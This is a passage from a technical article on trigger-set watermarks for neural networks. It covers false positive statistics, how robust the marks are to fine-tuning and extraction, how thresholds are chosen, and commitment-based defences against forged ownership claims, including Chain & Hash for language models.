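A small reduction in p greatly lowers an innocent model's chance of passing, because the model has to match many triggers by luck in the same test. In Guo and Potkonjak's example, the test has 20 triggers and allows five misses. A model needs 15 matches to pass, so halving p divides the chance by roughly 2^15, or about 33,000. They put the reduction at over 25,000-fold. They say that their formula assumes the triggers are independent of one another.

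### Random labels cancel out a model's habits

If the owner draws each trigger's label at random, separately and without looking at any model's answers, the calculation is right even if nobody knows how independent models tend to answer.

Suppose an innocent model answers "frog" to every strange picture. If the owner drew the labels at random from ten, about a tenth of the triggers have the label "frog", and the model matches only those. The same rate applies to models with subtler habits, because whatever answer a model gives to a trigger, the owner had a one in ten chance of drawing that answer as the label. The owner drew each label separately, so the matches are also independent. As Poursiami and colleagues point out, p is 1 divided by the number of labels whatever bias the suspect model has. The randomness in the binomial sum comes from the owner's draw, so the model need not behave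 randomly.

Adi and colleagues require each chosen label to be wrong. If the triggers have true labels, the owner therefore draws from nine labels instead of ten, and p can be as high as one in nine. A threshold of 14 matches out of 50 would still give a false positive rate of 0.08 per cent.

Poursiami and colleagues tested the formula by experiment. They generated trigger sets from secret keys and ran them on models unrelated to those keys, some unmarked and some carrying a different watermark. They ran 36,000 trials on each of four tasks: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, spoken letters and smartphone motion-sensor data.

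| Task | Labels | Threshold (of 50) | Predicted false positives | Measured false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 11 | 0.935% | 0.925% |
| Digits | 10 | 14 | 0.029% | 0.014% |
| Clothing | 10 | 11 | 0.935% | 0.966% |
| Clothing | 10 | 14 | 0.029% | 0.042% |
| Spoken letters | 26 | 7 | 0.291% | 0.281% |
| Spoken letters | 26 | 8 | 0.061% | 0.067% |
| Motion sensors | 6 | 16 | 0.573% | 0.547% |
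| Motion sensors | 6 | 18 | 0.077% | 0.056% |

The measured rates are close to the formula's predictions. The largest relative gaps are in the rows for 14 matches, where the formula predicts about 10 false positives in 36,000 trials. There were about 5 for the digits and about 15 for the clothing, which is normal random variation for counts that small.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than its 36,000 trials might suggest. Poursiami and colleagues repeated each experiment with three random seeds, so they must have tested a modest number of models on thousands of different trigger sets. This is the right way to check whether random keys produce the predicted rate, and they do. But it samples few independent models, and it doesn't cover owners who depart from the procedure by deliberately picking triggers that other people's models misclassify.

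Random labels also help explain some of the figures of Liu and colleagues. For the scheme of Adi and colleagues they found 10 and 15 per cent on the two ten-label tasks, about what we would expect from the highest scorer among several models that each match one trigger in ten. Random labels don't explain the 30 per cent for the near-invisible marks. If the owner had drawn each of the 100 labels separately and at random from nine wrong ones, a model would score 30 or more about once in four million tests, however it tends to label pictures. In that scheme the labels must depend on the pictures or on one another. The 25.7 per cent on the two-label task is well below the 50 or so that random labels would give, so those labels can't have been an even random draw either, though here the departure from chance favours the accused.

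I therefore think a low threshold is fair to the accused when the owner can show that the labels came from a separate random draw for each trigger. Otherwise the owner should measure how independent models behave or require far more matches.

### When every trigger has the same label

Many schemes give all the triggers the same label, so the owner draws one label at random instead of 50. If an independent model answers "frog" to every trigger and the owner happened to draw "frog", the model scores 50 out of 50. With ten labels, such a model has a one in ten chance of matching the owner's label. Raising the threshold does not help, because the model scores either 50 or 0.

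Independent models can have the same average match rate but very different false positive rates. Suppose that they match 10 per cent of 50 triggers on average. Each model might match about five triggers, or nine models in ten might match none and the tenth might match all 50. At a threshold of 14 matches, the false positive rate is 0.03 per cent in the first case and 10 per cent in the second.

*DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten kinds of trigger on unmarked models, and its results are consistent with this. With abstract images and varied labels, the unmarked models matched 9.66 per cent of the labels on CIFAR-10 and 12.62 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten classes. Both figures are near the expected 10 per cent. With unrelated pictures that all shared one label, the unmarked models matched 18.56 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 1.10 per cent on Fashion-MNIST,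 because the score depended on how often the model happened to favour that label.

Their own scheme, DeepTracer, also uses a single label. Each trigger is a collage of four shrunken photographs, each from a different class. To keep false positives down, Yang and colleagues choose the label that an unmarked model is least likely to give such collages, then discard any collage that the model gives that label anyway. A suspect model counts as stolen if it matches more than 20 per cent of the 2,000 remaining triggers.

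The binomial sum would understate the false positive rate for those numbers, because it assumes 2,000 separate questions and the 2,000 collages are variations on one. Under that assumption, a model guessing at random among ten labels would match about 200 triggers, give or take 13, and would almost never match 400. Yang and colleagues didn't use the sum to set their threshold. They chose 20 per cent after testing many marked and unmarked models and finding that it separated the two.

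For language models, the owner usually can't calculate p, because a model that writes text has no fixed list of equally likely answers. A chance match is surely very rare, but the owner has to test the triggers on independent models to show this. An owner who picks each reply at random from a fixed list can calculate p, which is 1 divided by the length of the list.

### What a few clean models can show

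Where the formula does not apply, the owner has to train or collect independent models and test them. If none of them passes, that is reassuring, but it does not show that the false positive rate is zero.

If the false positive rate is f, the chance that the test flags none of n independent models is (1 − f)^n. An owner who gets that result can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any f that would make it less than 5 per cent likely. Solving (1 − f)^n = 0.05 gives f ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ten clean models are therefore compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 30 per cent (26 by the exact formula). Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes 300 clean models, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000.

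This is feasible for small classifiers. Liu and colleagues trained an independent CIFAR-10 model in 18 minutes on one graphics chip, so training 3,000 on the same chip would take a little over five weeks. Training that many isn't feasible when each network takes weeks.

Testing one unmarked model on 100 triggers gives a fair estimate of that model's match rate, but little information about how much the rate varies between developers' models. Estimating that variation requires testing more models rather than more triggers.

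Setting the threshold at the highest score among several independent models has a similar weakness. If the judge tests k models and the accused's model is another of the same sort, each of the k + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest score. An innocent developer's model therefore exceeds the threshold with probability 1/(k + 1), which is one in eleven if the judge tests ten models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an innocent model can exceed a threshold set in this way.

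Bachina, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *GENIE*, try to get a strong guarantee from few models. Their watermark, also called GENIE, is for networks that predict missing links in a graph, such as which members of a social network are likely to know each other. They measure the trigger-set scores of a few marked and unmarked models, fit a smooth curve to each group, and draw large blocks of simulated scores from the curves. They then look for a threshold that separates the two groups without error. If five blocks of a million simulated scores contain no error, the reasoning behind the rule of three gives an error rate below one in a million with 99.3 per cent confidence.

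The one-in-a-million figure is calculated correctly from the fitted curves, but it depends on their shape far from any real measurement. Drawing another million numbers from a curve adds no information about models that nobody has trained. Bachina and colleagues say that as few as four models per group can be enough if the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). But four models provide almost no information about the rare high scores that would worry an accused developer.

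The false positive tests in *DeepTracer* are more informative because Yang and colleagues varied how they made the independent models. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model matched 0.06 per cent of the triggers. An independent model trained with CutMix matched 4.50 per cent, 75 times as many. CutMix is a common technique that pastes a piece of one training picture into another, and the resulting pictures happen to resemble the owner's collages. Models carrying other collage-style watermarks matched between 3.29 and 7.64 per cent.

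All of these scores are well under 20 per cent, and Yang and colleagues report a false positive rate of zero in every scenario. They repeated the training with different random seeds but don't say how many times, so we can't use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the true rate. It is more useful to know that the highest score was less than half the threshold, even among models chosen to be difficult.

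### Testing many suspects

A false positive rate of 0.1 per cent may be safe for a single suspect. But queries cost little, and an owner might run the triggers on every image classifier available online. If 10,000 of those models are independent, that rate produces ten false hits on average.

The 0.1 per cent rate of false hits is an average over all the trigger sets the owner might have drawn, and the hits may be concentrated in a few of those sets. Independent models tend to make similar predictions, so if many of a set's labels happen to agree with those predictions, the set can match many models at once. Most owners would then see few or no false hits, but a small number would see hundreds. An owner can guard against this by testing the set on some independent models before embedding it.

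The usual correction for running many tests is to divide the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false hit in 10,000 tests below 0.1 per cent, each test needs an error rate below one in 10^7. With 50 triggers and ten random labels, that raises the threshold from 14 matches to 20. The increase is small because the binomial tail falls steeply. The same correction applies when an owner has planted several trigger sets and tries each on one suspect model, or repeats a test with slightly different settings until it succeeds.

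A related mistake is to read a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent as a 99.9 per cent chance that the suspect is a copy. The rate is the share of innocent models that pass the test. The owner wants to know what share of the models that pass are copies, which also depends on how common copies are among the models tested.

Suppose that one suspect in 1,000 is a copy, and that the test catches 95 per cent of copies. Out of 100,000 suspects, 100 are copies, and the test flags 95 of them. The other 99,900 are innocent, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent the test flags about 100 of them too. Only about 49 per cent of the 195 or so flagged models are therefore copies.

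The same hit means much more if the owner had a good reason to suspect that particular model. If a former employee left with the file and opened a rival service a month later, the owner might put the chance of copying at one in two before running any test. A hit then raises that chance to 99.9 per cent. A court that hears only the false positive rate, and not how the owner came to test this model, can't tell which of the two situations applies.

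Raising the threshold also helps. At 20 matches out of 50, with random labels, fewer than one innocent model in 40 million would pass, and nearly every hit in the scan of 100,000 suspects would be a copy. But this helps the owner only if real copies still score 20 or more after the copyist has modified them.

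## How far can agreement fall in a real copy, and where should the threshold sit?

An exact copy of a model's file gives the same answers as the original, so it matches the same triggers, usually all of them. But copyists usually change the file, either for ordinary reasons, such as training the model further on their own data, or to weaken or remove the watermark. Either kind of change can lower the agreement rate, and extraction usually lowers it more. If the rate falls below the threshold, the test misses the copy.

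### Why a copy loses matches

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new data. Each step adjusts the parameters to fit the new examples, which don't train the model to keep its answers to the triggers. The model keeps those answers only if the parameters don't change too much.

A model can be compressed by pruning, which sets the least important parameters to zero, or by quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer digits. Neither usually lowers agreement on the trigger set much until it also damages the model. Lee and colleagues pruned 55 marked models and recorded the lowest agreement rate they could reach while losing less than 5 per cent in accuracy. Agreement fell below 80 per cent in only seven of them. Yang and colleagues quantised a CIFAR-10 model that they had extracted from a model with their own watermark. With 4 bits per parameter, it still matched 99 per cent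 of the triggers, and its accuracy fell from 76 to 70 per cent. With 3 bits, agreement fell to 38 per cent, but accuracy fell to 12 per cent, little better than guessing.

Extraction weakens the watermark more, because the new model starts from fresh parameters and copies mostly what ordinary pictures activate in the original. Yang and colleagues, using the abstract images of Adi and colleagues as triggers, found the same split between triggers and ordinary pictures that Jia and colleagues had found.

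How much of the mark carries over depends partly on what the service returns. Yang and colleagues marked a CIFAR-10 model with Adi and colleagues' scheme, then extracted it by sending it a large pool of public photographs. The copy matched 44 per cent of the triggers when the service returned a score for every class, and 25 per cent when it returned only the top label. The copy made from full scores was also more accurate, at 80 per cent against 74. Two other extraction methods gave copies that matched only 9 to 19 per cent of the triggers, close to the 10 per cent expected by chance. Those copies were only 19 to 63 per cent accurate, compared with about 85 for the original, so the owner loses less by missing them.

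### When is it still my model?

Adi and colleagues asked how much someone can change a model before its maker can no longer claim it. They assumed a copyist with as much data and training time as the original owner, and tried four kinds of fine-tuning. A classifier's last layer turns the network's internal description of a picture into a score for each class, and the tests differ in how they treat it:

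1. Train only the last layer further.
2. Train all the layers further.
3. Replace the last layer's parameters with random numbers and train only that layer.
4. Replace the last layer's parameters with random numbers and train all the layers.

Models that learned the triggers from the start of training kept roughly the same agreement rate in all four tests, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Models that learned them later did worse, and the fourth test cut their agreement sharply on CIFAR-100.

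Adi and colleagues also trained models with marks from the start on different tasks, and restored the original last layer for the trigger test.

| Original task | New task | Accuracy on the new task | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (another set of photographs) | 81.87% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 77.3% | 62% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet again | 66.62% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 90.53% | 24% |

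For a changed model, they keep their limit of ε on both ordinary errors and missed triggers. The original creator can still claim any model that stays within both limits. They left it to future work to define in theory how much change is too much.

The last row of the table shows a weakness in the rule. The model there matches 24 of 100 triggers, so it would pass only if ε were at least 0.76, but the proof by Adi and colleagues requires ε to be below 0.5. The model therefore fails the rule, even though they trained it from their own marked model. They call the 24 per cent significant because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. If the labels were drawn at random, an independent model would match 24 or more of the 100 triggers less than once in 10^49 tests. The rule measures how much a model still resembles the original, but an owner alleging theft needs to show where the model came from, and a much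 lower score can be enough for that.

### Harsher tests

Lee and colleagues argued in 2021 that earlier fine-tuning tests had been too weak. They put 11 kinds of trigger set into models for five datasets, giving the 55 marked models mentioned above. They then altered each one without access to its original training data, and counted a mark as lost only if the model stayed nearly as accurate as before.

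After fine-tuning, agreement was below 10 per cent in 19 of the 55 models and below 80 per cent in 36. After extraction, it was below 10 per cent in 16 and below 80 per cent in 26. Three of the models, all with entangled triggers, had scored below 80 per cent before anyone altered them, so a few of these failures come from watermarks that were never properly embedded. After fine-tuning, one scheme that uses unrelated pictures kept over 92 per cent agreement on all five datasets, while another scheme kept between 2 and 40 per cent. If the copyist knew which scheme the owner had used, extraction defeated all 11 schemes at an 80 per cent threshold.

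For the scheme of Adi and colleagues, Lee and colleagues measured these agreement rates:

| Dataset | After fine-tuning | After extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 51% | 41% |
| Traffic signs | 51% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 24% |
| Small ImageNet photographs | 100% | 65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26% | 2% |

A threshold of 90 per cent would catch one of these ten copies, and a threshold of 40 per cent would catch six. A threshold of 21 per cent, which is enough to rule out chance for 100 random labels and ten classes, would catch nine. The tenth copy matched two triggers, where one match is expected by chance. That copy also performed poorly, since the CIFAR-100 models lost much of their accuracy during extraction.

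These figures are far below what Adi and colleagues found for fine-tuning, most likely because Adi and colleagues used the small adjustments that end an ordinary training run, while Lee and colleagues chose stronger settings. The agreement rate after fine-tuning therefore depends on both the mark and how the copyist fine-tunes, and a determined copyist can damage the mark more than a published test did.

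Lukas and others published a systematic study of the robustness of image-classifier watermarks in 2022, and later researchers have adopted its practice of reporting detection at a fixed false positive rate. The tester scores a group of unmarked models, sets the threshold so that at most 5 per cent of them pass, and reports the share of altered copies that also pass. This makes schemes comparable even if their raw agreement rates mean different things. For example, 30 per cent agreement is strong evidence under one scheme and ordinary for an independent model under another.

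*Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* uses this measure on 20 unmarked and 20 altered models per test. On CIFAR-10, the measure detected only 20 per cent of the copies marked with the scheme of Adi and colleagues, both after fine-tuning and after distillation. The copyist in these tests had a fifth of the original training data.

A threshold that wrongly flags one unmarked model in 20 is suitable for comparing schemes, but it is far too loose for accusing someone of copying. An estimate from only 20 models is also imprecise. If one of 20 unmarked models exceeds the threshold, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

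### Three ways to set a threshold

Liu and colleagues describe three rules that a judge might use. For each rule, the judge trains a marked model with the scheme in question, makes a trigger set and fixes the threshold before any claim arrives, so the threshold is the same for every claimant.

The independent rule sets the threshold at the highest score among several independent models. This makes it hard for a copy to escape, but an innocent model may still score higher. The extracted rule sets the threshold at the lowest score among several copies that the judge derives from the marked model. Few innocent models will reach it, but a copyist can escape by changing the model only a little more than the judge did. The mixed rule uses the average score of both groups, which Liu and colleagues consider the most sensible choice in practice.

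The table gives the thresholds that the mixed and extracted rules produce, for trigger sets of 100 inputs.

| Scheme | CIFAR-10, mixed | CIFAR-10, extracted | ImageNet (ten classes), mixed | ImageNet (ten classes), extracted | Two-label faces, mixed | Two-label faces, extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | 29.0% | 48.0% | 23.5% | 32.0% | 42.4% | 59.0% |
| Entangled triggers | 32.9% | 64.0% | 37.5% | 63.0% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
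| Near-invisible marks, called Li (b) | 61.5% | 100.0% | 65.0% | 100.0% | 55.5% | 56.0% |
| DAWN | 38.5% | 76.0% | 42.5% | 82.0% | 26.0% | 45.0% |
| Adversarial-example fingerprint | 57.5% | 87.0% | 30.0% | 46.0% | 28.5% | 36.0% |

The extracted figures are the scores of the weakest copies, so they show what a fixed threshold would miss. A 90 per cent threshold would have missed the weakest copy in 13 of the 15 combinations of scheme and dataset, and a 40 per cent threshold would have missed it in three.

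Real copies will probably score lower than these. Liu and colleagues made these "extracted models" by training the marked model further on its own answers, and they say the results are very similar to the original. A copy trained from scratch keeps less of the mark, as tests by Yang and colleagues show.

A 40 per cent rule is not safe for every scheme either. With near-invisible marks on the face dataset, the best independent model matched 55 per cent of the triggers and the weakest copy 56 per cent, so a threshold could separate the two groups by only about one point. With entangled triggers on the same dataset, the copies scored lower than the best independent model, 2.0 against 3.7 per cent. Judges who calibrate the test beforehand would discover this and could refuse to use the scheme for that task, but owners who apply a standard threshold would miss it.

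Each mixed threshold in the table is halfway between the independent and extracted ones. For Adi and colleagues' scheme on CIFAR-10, those are 10 and 48 per cent, so the mixed threshold is 29 per cent. The midpoint does not depend on how widely the scores in each group vary, or on whether a false accusation is worse than a missed copy. It happens to work well for this scheme. If the owner drew each label at random from the nine wrong ones, an independent model would match 29 or more of 100 triggers less than once in a million tests.

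### An illustration with overlapping scores

In this made-up example, independent models match 25 per cent of the triggers on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Altered copies match 70 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The match rates in both groups follow a bell curve.

| Threshold | Independent models that pass | Copies that the test misses |
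|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| 70% | about 1 in 300,000 | 50% |
| 95% | about 1 in 10^12 | 95% |

With a threshold of 40 per cent agreement, the test detects nearly every copy but also wrongly flags one independent model in 15. At 70 per cent, it flags almost no independent models but misses half the copies. Raising the threshold to 95 per cent gives innocent developers no extra protection they need, and the test then detects little except unmodified copies. A threshold of 56 per cent would wrongly flag about one independent model in 1,000 and miss 18 per cent of the copies.

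The very small rates in the table, like GENIE's one in a million, are only as reliable as the assumed bell curve.

Independent models are a better guide than copies to where the threshold should sit. An owner can sample independent models, or calculate their scores when the labels are random, whereas the scores of copies depend on what an unknown copyist did. The accused also has a clear interest in a low false positive rate. The owner should therefore choose a false positive rate that suits the use, find the lowest threshold that achieves it, and use the copies' scores to estimate how often the test will detect a copy. An owner can tolerate one false alarm in 100 when deciding whether to investigate a rival, but should want far fewer before suing.

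Reporting the score itself also helps. In the example, a score of 50 per cent is about six times as common among copies as among independent models, and a score of 70 per cent is about 17,000 times as common. A test with a 40 per cent threshold gives both scores the same verdict. A score below the threshold doesn't clear a suspect model, since copies can also score low.

### Marks that last longer, and what they cost

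An owner can avoid some of this trade-off by using a mark that survives copying better, so that the two groups of scores lie further apart. The entangled triggers of Jia and colleagues were an early attempt. *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* compares them with several later schemes, including its own proposal, TOPMark. The others include MEA-Defender (2024), which combines pictures from two ordinary classes into one trigger, and CFW (class-feature watermark, 2026), which is also meant to survive extraction.

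The detection rates below are averages over fine-tuning, two kinds of pruning and distillation, with the threshold set so that 5 per cent of unmarked models pass. Without a watermark, the models had 94.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 75.6 per cent on CIFAR-100.

| Scheme | Accuracy lost, CIFAR-10 (points) | Accuracy lost, CIFAR-100 (points) | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | 0.5 | 1.0 | 64.5% |
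| Entangled triggers | 3.1 | 6.4 | 80.5% |
| Certified watermark, tested with the file | 2.2 | 3.4 | 88.6% |
| Certified watermark, tested by query | 2.2 | 3.4 | 62.3% |
| MEA-Defender | 17.7 | 15.7 | 62.5% |
| CFW | 0.9 | 2.2 | 79.5% |
| TOPMark | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.5% |

Some individual results are worse than the averages. CFW caught every copy after fine-tuning but none after one kind of pruning on a third dataset. The accuracy losses are also uncertain, because they depend on how well the researchers reproduced each other's schemes. Yang and colleagues found that MEA-Defender reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.8 points, compared with 17.7 here.

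*Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* offers an explanation for why sturdier marks cost accuracy. A label chosen from C classes can carry at most log C units of information. If the label must also tell the user what is in the picture, then

information left for the mark ≤ log C − information about the picture

If a classifier labelled every picture correctly, the picture would fully determine the label, leaving no room for a watermark. An experiment on CIFAR-10 used 250 rotated photographs of one class as triggers. The model's accuracy fell by 11.3 points when all the triggers had the same wrong label and by 2.3 points when each had a random label. With random labels, however, agreement fell from 92 per cent to 16 per cent after fine-tuning and 13 per cent after distillation. Random labels make the false positive rate easy to calculate, so an owner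 may have to choose between a mark that is easy to defend statistically and one that lasts.

The paper's claim that this is a deadlock for any test that sees only labels seems too strong. Yang and colleagues also used one wrong label and a label-only test, with collages of four photographs as triggers. Their CIFAR-10 model lost no accuracy, and extracted copies matched 99 per cent of the triggers when the service returned scores and 75 per cent when it returned only labels. A collage has no single true label to compete with the chosen one, but it still looks enough like ordinary pictures for the copy to learn the mark. With the same triggers on CIFAR-100 and a weaker extraction method, agreement fell to 32 to 37 per cent, which is still above the 20 per cent threshold at which Yang and colleagues count a copy as stolen.

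TOPMark avoids the limit by using more of the output. The owner leaves the top label unchanged and trains the model to shift the probabilities of the less likely classes in a secret pattern. This works only if the suspect's service returns at least the top few probabilities, and its operator can stop returning them. The mark also weakens if the copyist saw only labels. Label-only extraction on CIFAR-100 reduced the detection rate to 55 per cent, although the copy's accuracy also fell, from 75.6 to 52.5 per cent.

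The 2022 paper on certified watermarks takes a different approach and proves how far agreement can fall. The tester adds random noise to the suspect model's parameters many times, counts the matches each time and takes the median. The size of the noise, σ, is its standard deviation. Suppose a copyist has moved the parameters a total distance r from the owner's model, where r is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The median then can't be lower than a certain percentile of the owner's own noisy scores, namely

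Φ(−r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If r equals σ, that is the 16th percentile. So if 84 per cent of the noisy versions of the owner's model match at least 80 of 100 triggers, every model within distance σ has a median of at least 80, whatever the copyist did to it. The owner can set the threshold at 80 and know that no copy within that distance will escape.

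The guarantee holds only within that distance. Extraction starts from fresh parameters, which may lie outside it, so the proof does not apply to an extracted model. With access to the file, the test caught every altered copy on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning or pruning, but only 60 per cent after distillation. With queries alone, it caught 45 per cent after fine-tuning and the same share after distillation. The certificate limits only the risk of missing a copy, so the owner still has to measure how independent models score.

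### A mark that a person can see

In *ClearStamp*, Krauß, Stang and Dmitrienko object to any rigid threshold. They compare a damaged watermark to a stamp on a picture. If someone erased 70 per cent of the stamp, a viewer could still see plainly that it had been there, but a program that reduces the evidence to one number and compares it with a cut-off would report no watermark.

Their method trains a network to classify pictures as usual when run forwards. When run backwards with the same parameters, the network turns a secret list of numbers into a picture, such as the letters "ABCD". The owner runs the suspect model backwards on the secret list and looks at the picture.

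Krauß and colleagues measured how closely the recovered pictures resembled the secret ones, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no similarity. In one test, a copyist who knew the method tried to erase the mark. The model's accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 89.1 to 78.6 per cent and the similarity score fell to 0.11, but the researchers judged the letters still recognisable. Unmarked models scored 0.00 and −0.06. A threshold low enough to catch the damaged mark would be close to those scores, so a person looking at the pictures may well do better here than a fixed threshold.

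To check for this mark, the owner needs the suspect model's parameters, which usually means waiting for litigation. Embedding it also made training take about 40 per cent longer. Krauß and colleagues consider copyists who fine-tune, prune or overwrite the model, but not those who extract it, and there is no reason to expect an extracted model to produce the secret picture when someone runs it backwards. Their networks were also fairly weak, reaching about 89 per cent on handwritten digits where those of Lee and colleagues reached 99, so it is unclear how well the mark would survive in a model accurate enough to be worth copying.

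Human judgement also has an error rate, even if nobody has recorded it. Krauß and colleagues describe an observer who knows the secret picture, and people who expect to see "ABCD" may find it in noise. A judge could avoid this by asking someone who has not seen the secret to read the letters. If the owner drew four letters at random, a guesser would get all four right once in 456,976 tries, and at least three right about once in 4,500. The judge would still need a threshold for how many correct letters are enough, but its false positive rate would be known.

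## What stops someone from inventing a trigger set after the event?

Every false positive rate given so far assumes that the claimant picked the labels without knowing how the suspect model would answer. A claimant who already knows the answers can choose labels that produce any score. In the ten-blob example, the rival alleged that the company had done this by copying down the service's own answers. With 100 blobs and ten labels, the binomial sum would still put the probability of a perfect match at one in 10^100.

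A claimant can also use photographs to fake a trigger set. Szyller and colleagues point out that a claimant with their own classifier can run the same pictures through both models, keep those on which the two disagree, and use the rival's answers as the chosen labels. A claimant who has the suspect model's file can also alter pictures to produce mistakes. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the claimant makes tiny changes to pictures of apples, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, until a CIFAR-10 classifier labels each one "airplane". The claimant then says that apples labelled "airplane" were the watermark all along.

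A trigger set invented after the event looks just like a genuine one, but the claimant has no evidence that it existed before they could query the suspect model.

### Sealing the list in advance

A commitment provides that evidence without revealing the list. To commit to the label "frog", the owner adds a long random string to the word, runs both through a cryptographic hash function and publishes the output. Later the owner opens the commitment by revealing the word and the string, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one.

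A commitment must be hiding, meaning nobody can work out the secret from the published output. If the owner hashed the label without a random string, a thief could hash all ten labels and see which one matches. The commitment must also be binding, meaning the owner cannot later open the same output as "truck". That would require finding a second string that gives the same output when combined with "truck", which is infeasible.

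Adi and colleagues use commitments in a scheme with three procedures:

1. To generate the keys, the owner draws n triggers, n labels and 2n random strings, and computes a separate commitment for each trigger and each label. The triggers, labels and strings are the secret marking key. The 2n commitments are the verification key, which the owner can publish.
2. To mark the model, the owner trains the chosen answers into it.
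3. To verify a claim, the judge takes both keys and the suspect model, confirms that every label is wrong for its trigger, checks that every commitment opens correctly, and counts the matches.

A hash doesn't show when it was made, so the owner also needs a record that nobody can backdate. Adi and colleagues suggest a time-stamped bulletin board such as a blockchain, but they require only that the commitments become public before verification. Read literally, this would let a claimant query a rival's model on Monday, publish commitments to its answers on Tuesday and ask for a test on Wednesday. The commitments have to predate the claimant's first chance to query the suspect model. Poursiami and colleagues have the owner commit before deploying the marked model, which also defeats a claim by an outsider who queries the owner's service and registers the answers.

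### What the theorem covers

Adi and colleagues prove that a marked model passes the ownership test and is about as accurate as an unmarked one. They also prove three security properties. Non-trivial ownership means that nobody can prepare keys in advance that let them claim a model they have not seen. Unforgeability means that nobody who knows only the published commitments can pass the test as the owner. Unremovability means that removing the mark while keeping the model's accuracy takes about as much work as training a new model.

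In the definition of non-trivial ownership, the attacker fixes the keys before anyone trains the model, which is the order of events an honest dispute needs. Binding stops the attacker from changing the list afterwards. The rest of the proof is the count of expected misses already described.

The proof of unforgeability shows that no program can take the owner's commitments and produce a marking key that opens them. If such a program existed, we could replace one of the commitments with a stranger's, which holds an unrelated secret. Commitments hide their contents, so the program could not detect the swap and would open that commitment too, almost certainly to a different value from the one inside. That is infeasible because commitments are binding.

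These proofs need a vast number of possible inputs, a secure commitment scheme and what Adi and colleagues call a strong backdoor. In a strong backdoor, two randomly drawn trigger sets almost never overlap, and nobody without the triggers can remove the trained-in answers in a limited time. Later experiments contradict the second requirement, since fine-tuning weakened most of the marks that Lee and colleagues tested. The guarantee of unremovability therefore does not describe real networks well. Non-trivial ownership and unforgeability do not depend on that requirement, so the proofs still protect against claims invented later, even when the mark can be removed. They do not protect against an owner who commits in advance to triggers that most models will get wrong in the same way.

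### Tying the list to a person

A dated commitment shows that somebody had the list on that day, but not who it was. Once the secrets are revealed at a hearing, everyone present could open the commitments too. An owner can avoid this problem with a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a private key can compute and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The owner can sign the commitments before publishing them, or generate the triggers from a signed statement of ownership.

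Other schemes derive the answers from a secret key. Poursiami and colleagues generate both the triggers and their labels from one key, so the owner needs to time-stamp only a hash of that key. In DAWN, a watermark for online services by Szyller and colleagues, the service computes a 256-bit hash from each queried picture and a secret key. The first 128 bits determine whether the customer gets a wrong answer, and the other 128 determine how the most likely labels are shuffled. A customer cannot predict which answers are wrong, and repeating a query gives the same result. Because customers send different pictures, each gets a different trigger set, so a match also identifies the account that supplied the training data.

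Derived labels make invention harder because a claimant can no longer write down the model's answers as the labels, and must instead try one key after another until enough labels match. At Poursiami and colleagues' threshold of 14 matches out of 50, about one unrelated key in 3,400 passes on a ten-label model. Finding one would take roughly 170,000 queries, which is feasible, so a threshold this low is safe only with a dated key. At 25 matches the search would take about 10^12 keys.

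### Questions bound to their answers

*Hey, That's My Model!* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) applies the same idea to language models with a method called Chain & Hash. The owner writes a set of questions, typically ten, and a list of 256 short replies such as "Sure" or "Absolutely". The owner then hashes each question together with all the questions and replies. The last byte of the output, a number from 0 to 255, picks the reply to that question. Finally, the owner trains the model to give those replies.

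Hashing the whole set for each reply makes the scheme a chain. If each reply depended only on its own question, an inventor could reword one question about 256 times until the hash picked the reply that the model already gives, then move on to the next. Ten matches would take about 2,560 attempts. In a chain, rewording any question changes the reply assigned to every other one, so the inventor has to get all ten right at once, and each attempt has a one in 256^10 chance. *EverTracer* (2025) tests a method of this kind under the name HashChain, but describes hashing each question separately, which would lose this protection.

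The figure of 256^10 applies only if all ten replies must match, but Russinovich and colleagues accept a claim after two. That is reasonable for a question set fixed in advance, because unmarked models gave the assigned reply less than once in 1,000 questions, so the false positive rate is about one in 22,000. It is a poor defence against a set invented later. Suppose an inventor finds 20 questions that the model already answers with phrases on the list. There are 184,756 ways to pick ten of them, and each choice produces a new set of assigned replies. About one choice in 1,500 matches the model at least twice, so more than 100 choices would pass, and the inventor could find them on a laptop without querying the model again.

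Requiring eight matches would raise the number of choices a forger has to search to about 4 × 10^17. The test would still catch 93 per cent of unaltered copies, if a copy gives each reply with the 90 per cent probability that Russinovich and colleagues assume. Publishing a dated hash of the question set before release would be simpler and would keep the low threshold.

Russinovich and colleagues settle rival claims by looking at the earliest public version of the model. Suppose a company publishes a marked model, a second developer adds another mark to it, and a third party copies the result. The second developer's version and the third party's copy carry both marks, but the second developer cannot show its mark in the original. This works as long as nobody can find a question set that the original passes without further training, which is why the threshold matters.

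Russinovich and colleagues suggest combining Chain & Hash with the method of *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, which plants thousands of questions. This would reduce the number of questions an owner needs and remove the reliance on a trusted third party. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2026) also uses hashing, in its case to derive a mark stored in a network's parameters from a secret key, so that the mark resists forgery and overwriting by a second mark.

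### A dispute under DAWN

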